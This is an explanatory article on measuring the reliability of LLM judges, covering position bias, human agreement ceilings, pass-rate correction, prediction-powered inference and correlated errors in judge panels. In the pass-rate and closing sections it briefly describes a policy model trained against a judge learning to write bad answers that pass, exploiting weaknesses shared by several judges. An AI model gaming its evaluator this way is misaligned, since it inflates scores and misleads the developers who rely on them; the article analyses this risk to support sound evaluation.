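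Norman and colleagues also gave most of the judges the same pairs three to five times. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the most repeatable on MT-Bench, scoring 0.992 and 0.988 out of 1, but also had the strongest bias towards one answer position. Swapping the two answers changed Qwen's verdict in 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. High repeatability doesn't rule out position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

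The size of the position bias is less certain. The study defines it as the distance from an even split between the two positions and reports 0.192 for Qwen, which would mean that one position won 69% of the time. But if swapping the answers changes only 19% of verdicts, and ties are rare, one position cannot win more than about 59% of the time. The published figures may therefore be double what they should be under that definition.

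Position bias is stronger when the answers are close in quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 150,000 evaluations with 15 judges and found that the bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers and only weakly on the length of the text.

### Agreement among people

In the original MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, two people agreed on 81% of pairs and GPT-4 agreed with people on 85%. With ties included, the figures were 63% and 66%, which correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.49 if chance agreement is a third. A second person would therefore do no better than the kappa of 0.48 that Norman and colleagues report, even though it looks mediocre.

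Disagreement among people also limits how well any judge can score. Suppose that one answer in each pair is truly better, and that each person independently picks it with probability q. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 81% implies that q is about 0.89, so even a perfect judge would match an individual person only about 89% of the time. A judge that matched people 85% of the time would be right on about 94% of pairs.

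This calculation is too generous if the judge and the people share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that human labels bring human bias into the benchmarks. Their alternative, Sage, uses no human labels and tests judges against principles of rational choice. For example, a judge that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. But a judge that always chose the longer answer would satisfy this principle, so consistency alone cannot show that a judge is unbiased.

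Similarly, Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, compared LLM reviewers with the recorded human reviewers of 1,404 submissions to machine learning conferences, and found that a single LLM's scores agreed with a human reviewer's as well as another human's did. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal test of whether a model can replace human annotators, which needs only a modest number of labelled examples. For each annotator in turn, the test checks whether the model matches the remaining annotators about as well as that person does. Six models were tried on ten datasets, and they sometimes passed.

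### Correcting a pass rate

Many judges mark each answer as a pass or a fail, and developers report the share that passes. Two error rates determine how far this share is from the truth. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The judge's observed pass rate combines the good answers it passes with the bad ones it lets through:

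observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges, with people labelling a sample of answers to estimate the two error rates. If sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.7 and the judge passes 60% of answers, the corrected pass rate is (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.50.

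The formula fails if the error rates change after people have labelled the sample. Training against a judge can change them, because the policy may learn to write bad answers that pass. The table shows what happens if training lowers the judge's specificity to 0.5 without improving the answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
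| Specificity | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Judge's pass rate | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Corrected with the new error rates | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The raw score rises by 10 points and the wrongly corrected score by 17. The correction exaggerates the false improvement because it divides every change in the observed rate by 0.6, whether or not the answers got better.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one labelled sample for several models without justification. It advises researchers to report the judge's quality, J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), separately for each model. In the table, J falls from 0.6 for one model to 0.4 for the other, a difference large enough to suggest that they need separate corrections. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

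A low J also makes the corrected score unstable. A judge with the rates found in AICET's study, about 0.96 and 0.25, has a J of 0.21, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes an error of almost five points after correction. AICET's researchers instead used a regression fitted to human labels, which reduced the largest error on their 366 programs to 1.2%. They tested it only on existing models, so the result does not show whether the regression would still work on models trained against these judges. The project's paper, *Beyond Consensus* (2025), also found that models with high ratings on Chatbot Arena could be poor at catching bad feedback, so a judge's error rates have to be measured directly, not inferred from its general reputation.

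### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human labels with a judge's verdicts on a much larger set of outputs. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for the method, sets out the basic problem. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled set

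Suppose the judge from the last example passes 60% of 10,000 answers. People label 200 similar answers chosen at random and pass 100 of them, while the judge passes 120 of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is 10 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. The judge then passes 70% of the trained model's answers. In a new sample of 200, people again pass 100 but the judge passes 140, so the corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50.

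The method works here because people labelled the new model's answers. Reusing the old labels would give 0.60, which is still wrong but closer to the truth than the other formula's 0.67.

The advantage over simply averaging the 200 human labels is greater precision. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a refinement, PPI++, that adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts receive. The gain is usually expressed as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give an equally precise result without a judge. If n people's labels have a correlation of r with the judge's verdicts, and the unlabelled set is very large, then:

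effective sample size = n / (1 − r²)

In the example before training, r is 0.61, so 200 labels give an estimate as precise as 320 labels would alone. The table compares the three methods' margins of error, assuming a very large unlabelled set and 200 labels on the same kind of answers.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Average of the human labels alone | ±7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference (PPI++) | ±5 points |
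| Sensitivity and specificity formula | ±9 points |

When people have labeled some of the answers being scored, the sensitivity and specificity formula does worse than using those labels alone, because it uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates and then magnifies any mistakes in those estimates. Its advantage is that it can use labels from other answers, such as an earlier model's, but the judge's error rates may be different on those answers.

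Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would need 400 labels without the judge still needs at least 200 with it. This limit matters for developers who use current models to judge newer ones.

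The standard margins of error also assume that researchers fix the number of labels in advance. If they keep adding labels until the result looks convincing, the true uncertainty is larger than the stated margin. Leaderboards have a related problem when they use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking* extends the method to that case.

### Panels with shared errors

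Ding (2026) notes in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that companies increasingly use several LLM judges together. If every judge is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows. Kohli tested this by having nine models from seven developers classify 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of the datasets, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

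The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth depends on φ, the average correlation between two judges' errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

On the MNLI dataset, the correlation φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no panel, however large, could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. The table also includes a test on RewardBench.

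| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Expected if errors were independent | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, the panel's vote was still more accurate than a judge picked at random from its nine members, which averaged 67.5%. A panel therefore protects against an unlucky choice of judge, but someone with enough human labels to identify the best judge could use that judge alone and do about as well or better.

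Unanimous agreement among the judges was weaker evidence of a correct label than it appears. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people often disagreed about them too. But ambiguity is not the main cause of the shared errors, because the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label.

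Choosing judges from different developers did little to make their errors more independent. The average error correlation on MNLI was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation across all pairs from 0.39 to 0.46. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models, found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

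Human panels do better on the same datasets, where Kohli estimates that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. In Mueller's study of paper reviews, eight LLM reviewers together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. The eight also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Discussion among the LLM reviewers did not remove the shared errors. Mueller tried six remedies, including more varied models and prompts that discouraged conformity, but none both made the reviewers independent and improved their scores.

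A majority vote can make a shared fault worse. If nine judges each detect a bad answer 25% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority will detect it only about 5% of the time. Panels of lenient judges like those in AICET's study need a different voting rule or a correction based on human labels.

### Votes that allow for correlation

Another approach is to give less weight to judges that tend to vote together, as Podkopaev recommends in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (2026), a post on Amazon's research blog. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan tested a way of doing this with ten judges in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026). They used the votes, without human labels, to estimate how readily each judge votes yes and how strongly each pair of judges votes alike. If three judges almost always vote alike,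 together they may count for little more than one.

A more flexible version lets the correlations between judges depend on the right answer, so that their agreement is evidence about it. In an extreme case, every judge votes yes half the time whatever the right answer is, but the judges tend to vote alike only when the right answer is yes. The level of agreement would then reveal the answer, even though knowing which side got more votes would not help.

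The researchers tested both versions on whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a news summary is factually correct. The table shows accuracy with all ten judges.

| Task | Unlabelled items used for fitting | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Fixed correlations | Correlations that depend on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2,500 | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
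| Toxicity | 3,000 | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 1,000 | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Allowing for correlation between judges raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points over a weighted majority. On summaries, a simple majority was 56.1% accurate. About half the summaries were correct, so this is little better than guessing and suggests that most of the judges leaned towards the same verdict. The weighted majority allows for such leanings but ignores correlation, and it accounts for 18 points of the improvement over the simple majority.

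Kohli found that standard ways of weighting votes, which treat the judges as independent, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. A method that used the correlations between judges recovered 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI. *From Many Voices to One*, which models influences that several judges share, reports up to 25% less error from combining their scores. Balasubramanian and colleagues compare their method with other ways of voting but not with the best single judge, so their gains do not show that a panel is worth its extra cost.

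Google also recommends using at least two different models as judges and comparing their scores to detect when judging gets worse. This can expose a fault in one judge, but if a policy learns to exploit a weakness that both judges share, both scores will rise together and only new human labels will reveal the problem.
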